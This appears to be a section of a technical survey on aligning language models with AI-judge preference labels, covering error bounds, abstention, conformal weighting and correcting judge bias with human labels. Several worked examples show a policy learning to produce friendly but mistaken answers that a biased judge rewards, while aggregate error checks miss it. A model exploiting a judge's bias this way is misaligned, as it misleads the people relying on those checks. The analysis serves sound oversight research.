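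Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, study judges that score single answers. They assume that each score lies within a fixed distance of the answer's true quality, with independent errors across answers. Under these assumptions, judge error increases the number of samples needed, and the KL divergence between the trained policy and the best one has an upper bound proportional to that distance. They put the distance at 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would add about 5,200 samples to the 10,800 otherwise needed.

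The extra samples help only if the errors are independent, because a shared bias doesn't average out. Mohsin and colleagues estimated the distance by having the same judge score 200 solutions five times each. If a judge adds 0.3 to every friendly answer, it does so all five times, so the bias doesn't show up in the spread of the scores.

The limit on the policy's distance requires every answer's score to be within the stated distance, though it doesn't require independence. An accepted error rate can't guarantee this because it allows a few very large errors. The limit is also loose when $\beta$ is small. With $\beta = 0.1$, an error of 0.17 in each score can make an answer 30 times too likely.

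### What renewing the bound can catch

The best reply to the objection about bias is that people label fresh answers in every round. If the policy learns to write more friendly answers that contain mistakes, more of them appear in the calibration set. If the judge is wrong on all pairs that compare such an answer with an accurate one, and on 4% of other pairs, its error rate stays below 10% only while the affected pairs make up less than 6.25% of the accepted pairs. Renewing the bound each round therefore prevents a known error target from hiding a bias that affects a large share of the current pairs.

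A valid error bound gives much less protection when the affected answers are rare. Suppose the slips occur only in answers about medicine doses, which make up 0.5% of accepted pairs. Even if the judge is wrong on all of them, its overall error rate is about 4.5%. The policy could get all of its dose advice wrong while the judge's error rate stayed well below the limit. A calibration set of 500 accepted pairs would contain two or three dose pairs on average, and 8% of such sets would contain none.

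### Training only on the accepted pairs

The number of useful labels can also fall without changing the error rate. Suppose each round has 10,000 pairs. The judge accepts 82% of clear pairs, where one answer is obviously better, and 2% of close ones. In both groups, 10% of the labels it accepts are wrong.

| | Round one | Round five |
|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| Close pairs | 4,000 | 9,000 |
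| Accepted clear pairs | 4,920 | 820 |
| Accepted close pairs | 80 | 180 |
| Acceptance rate | 50% | 10% |
| Accepted error rate | 10% | 10% |

By round five, the policy makes few obvious mistakes, so most of its pairs are close. Training now uses 900 correct labels instead of 4,500, mostly for mistakes the policy has nearly stopped making. Some of the missing labels may be of little use, because people also disagreed more often on the pairs where Jung and colleagues' judges abstained. But a good policy needs to learn from close pairs to keep improving.

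Even if a judge makes no errors on the pairs it accepts, the policy can become biased because of the pairs it leaves out. If the better answer in clear pairs is usually the longer one, the policy may learn to write long answers. People might prefer the shorter answer in close pairs, but the judge leaves out almost all of those, so they do little to correct the bias.

Abstention can also unbalance errors that used to cancel out, just as the choice of informative pairs can. Du and colleagues measure the judge's bias towards a feature by the average of $\delta X$. Here $\delta$ is the judge's probability of preferring the first answer minus the human probability, and $X$ is the difference in the feature between the two answers. If $\omega$ is the factor by which selection makes a pair more common, the bias changes from $b$ to

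$$b_{\text{selected}} = b + \mathbb{E}\big[(\omega - 1)\,\delta X\big]$$

Here the judge does the selecting when it accepts or rejects a pair. Suppose a judge overrates friendliness by 10 percentage points on science questions and underrates it by 10 points on cooking questions, and the two topics are equally common. Its average bias over all pairs is zero. But if it accepts 80% of the science pairs and 20% of the cooking pairs, it overrates friendliness by an average of 6 points on the pairs used for training.

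People could label a random 200 of the 9,000 rejected pairs in round five, and each label would count 45 times in training. This restores the original mix on average, but 200 labels represent nine-tenths of the data. The developer can also escalate the rejected pairs to a stronger judge, as Jung and colleagues do.

### Giving uncertain pairs less influence

A softer alternative is to keep uncertain pairs in training but reduce their effect. *LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a conformal method to give each pair a set of plausible labels. Training pulls the policy's preference towards 50% if the set contains both labels, and towards $1 - \gamma/\alpha$ instead of certainty if it contains only one. The developer chooses $\gamma$, the allowed error rate of the label sets, and $\alpha$, the allowed error rate of the resulting ranges for the difference in quality between the answers.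 With $\gamma = 3\%$ and $\alpha = 30\%$, for example, the second target is 90%.

Their theorem bounds how far the trained policy falls short of the best one, which an accepted error rate can't do. It requires exchangeability and a correct preference model. They also prove that, in some cases, a bias remains however many unlabelled pairs the policy trains on. One source of bias is pulling the policy towards 50% when people prefer an answer 70% of the time.

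In the main experiment, which used rankings of six answers, the method predicted 66.6% of pairwise preferences correctly, compared with 66.5% for ordinary DPO. Its sets of plausible rankings were 2.8% smaller on average. Liu, Xu and colleagues leave online training to future work.

In *Conformal Feedback Alignment*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) weight each preference pair by the reliability of its answers rather than its label. They sample several answers to a prompt and treat an answer as more reliable if it is common or resembles the most common one. They calibrated the reliability score on 100 examples per dataset. With DPO, the weights raised GPT-4o's average quality grade by 0.5 to 1.6 points out of 100 across three models and three datasets. Weighting pairs by a language model's stated confidence in its own preference labels did worse than no weighting.

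These weights may not help against a consistent bias. If the policy has learnt to repeat a factual error, the error becomes common among the sampled answers, and the method treats it as reliable.

### One bias over eight rounds

Small errors can also build up. Suppose 2.5% of the first policy's answers are friendly but contain a slip, and the judge always prefers them to accurate ones. Each round of training triples the odds of such an answer, as in the first section's DPO example. The judge accepts all pairs, and when both answers have a slip or neither does, it is wrong 4% of the time. The table shows what happens if training continues regardless of the error rate.

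| Round | Answers with a slip | Error rate if all prompts are affected | Error rate if 4% of prompts are affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 8.7% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 7% | 16.7% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 41% | 50.4% | 5.9% |
| 6 | 86% | 26.9% | 4.9% |
| 8 | 98% | 7.3% | 4.1% |

The second column refers to answers to the affected prompts. If all prompts are affected, a fresh calibration set should reveal the problem in round two, when only 7% of answers contain a slip.

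The error rate then falls again, although the judge hasn't improved. The judge makes this error only when one answer has a slip and the other doesn't. By round eight, both answers in nearly every pair have slips, so the error is rarely possible. A developer who checked for the first time in round eight would find a lower error rate than in round one.

If only 4% of prompts are affected, the error rate never exceeds 6%. The developer could renew a 10% bound in every round and still end up with a policy that gets almost every answer to those prompts wrong.

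Random errors don't build up like this. If the judge mislabelled at random 5% of the pairs with one accurate and one inaccurate answer, the correct labels on the other 95% would still make inaccurate answers rarer in each round. Restarting each round from the original policy, as in Wolf and colleagues' best runs, also prevents the build-up, though the judge's bias still affects the latest round.

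### Correcting the loss with human labels

The human labels that certify the judge can also correct its influence on training. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, compute the DPO loss on $N$ judge labels and subtract an estimate of the judge's bias from $n$ human-labelled pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{corrected}} = \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N} \ell_j(\text{judge}) - \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\big[\ell_i(\text{judge}) - \ell_i(\text{human})\big]$$

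Here $\ell$ is the loss on one pair under the given label, and $w_i$ is the pair weight from the section on reweighting. If the human-labelled pairs come from the current policy, with the same selection rule, every weight is 1.

The correction comes only from pairs on which the judge and the human disagree. Suppose the developer has 5,000 judge labels and 500 human labels, and the judge's bias affects 5% of pairs. About 25 of the human-labelled pairs will then show the bias. Each counts as much as ten judge labels, so together they offset the roughly 250 wrong judge labels. If the bias affects only 0.5% of pairs, the correction depends on only two or three pairs.

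A low disagreement rate is useful here even when the errors are systematic. In Xia and colleagues' theorem, the part of the policy's shortfall that comes from the human sample depends on the disagreement rate divided by $n$, the number of human labels. Halving the disagreement rate therefore reduces this part as much as doubling the number of labels. But the theorem's disagreement condition applies to individual pairs, and a bound on the average disagreement doesn't establish that it holds for each pair.

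The experiments tested the method with judges deliberately biased towards the first answer, the longer one or the one most like their own writing. These judges agreed with the reference labels only 63% to 67% of the time. The corrected policies came close to policies trained on all the available clean labels. Models supplied many of the reference labels, including those for the summarisation and dialogue tasks, so the results apply to human preferences only indirectly.

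### Separate bounds for topics and features

A developer can also require the judge to meet the target on each important group of pairs, such as medical questions or pairs that differ in length. This prevents good results on common pairs from hiding errors on rare ones.

Checking ten groups in one round takes as many labels as checking one group in ten rounds, or about 7,000 for the judge in the section on new labels. Checking ten groups in each of ten rounds at the same overall confidence takes roughly 900 labels per check, or 90,000 in total. Meta has collected 1.4 million comparisons, so a large laboratory could collect this many labels, but most developers couldn't.

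When a group has fewer pairs than a certificate requires, people should label the whole group instead. For example, if questions about doses make up 0.5% of 5,000 accepted pairs, there are only 25 of them. Certifying an error rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence takes at least 29 correct labels, even when only one group is being certified.

Thresholds can also vary within a group. *Filtering with Confidence* (2025) uses a conformal method to filter generated training data with a threshold that adapts to each example. This could keep more pairs where the judge is reliable and fewer where it isn't, but the developer still needs enough human labels to tell these cases apart.

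The labels used to certify a judge's overall error rate can also be used to check whether it is biased towards a feature, such as friendliness. Suppose people have labelled 500 accepted pairs, and in 250 of them one answer is friendlier. People preferred the plainer answer in 120 of these, and the judge got 21 wrong (17.5%). They preferred the friendlier answer in the other 130, and the judge got 3 wrong (2.3%). The two rates differ by about four standard errors, whereas random errors would give similar rates. If the judge made 9 errors on the remaining 250 pairs, its overall error rate would be 6.6%, which is low enough to pass a 10% target.

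The developer can run this check for twenty features, with a stricter standard for each, but must think of the features first. Annotators can help by recording why they preferred an answer. If they give the same reason for several disagreements with the judge, the developer can test that feature on new labels in the next round.
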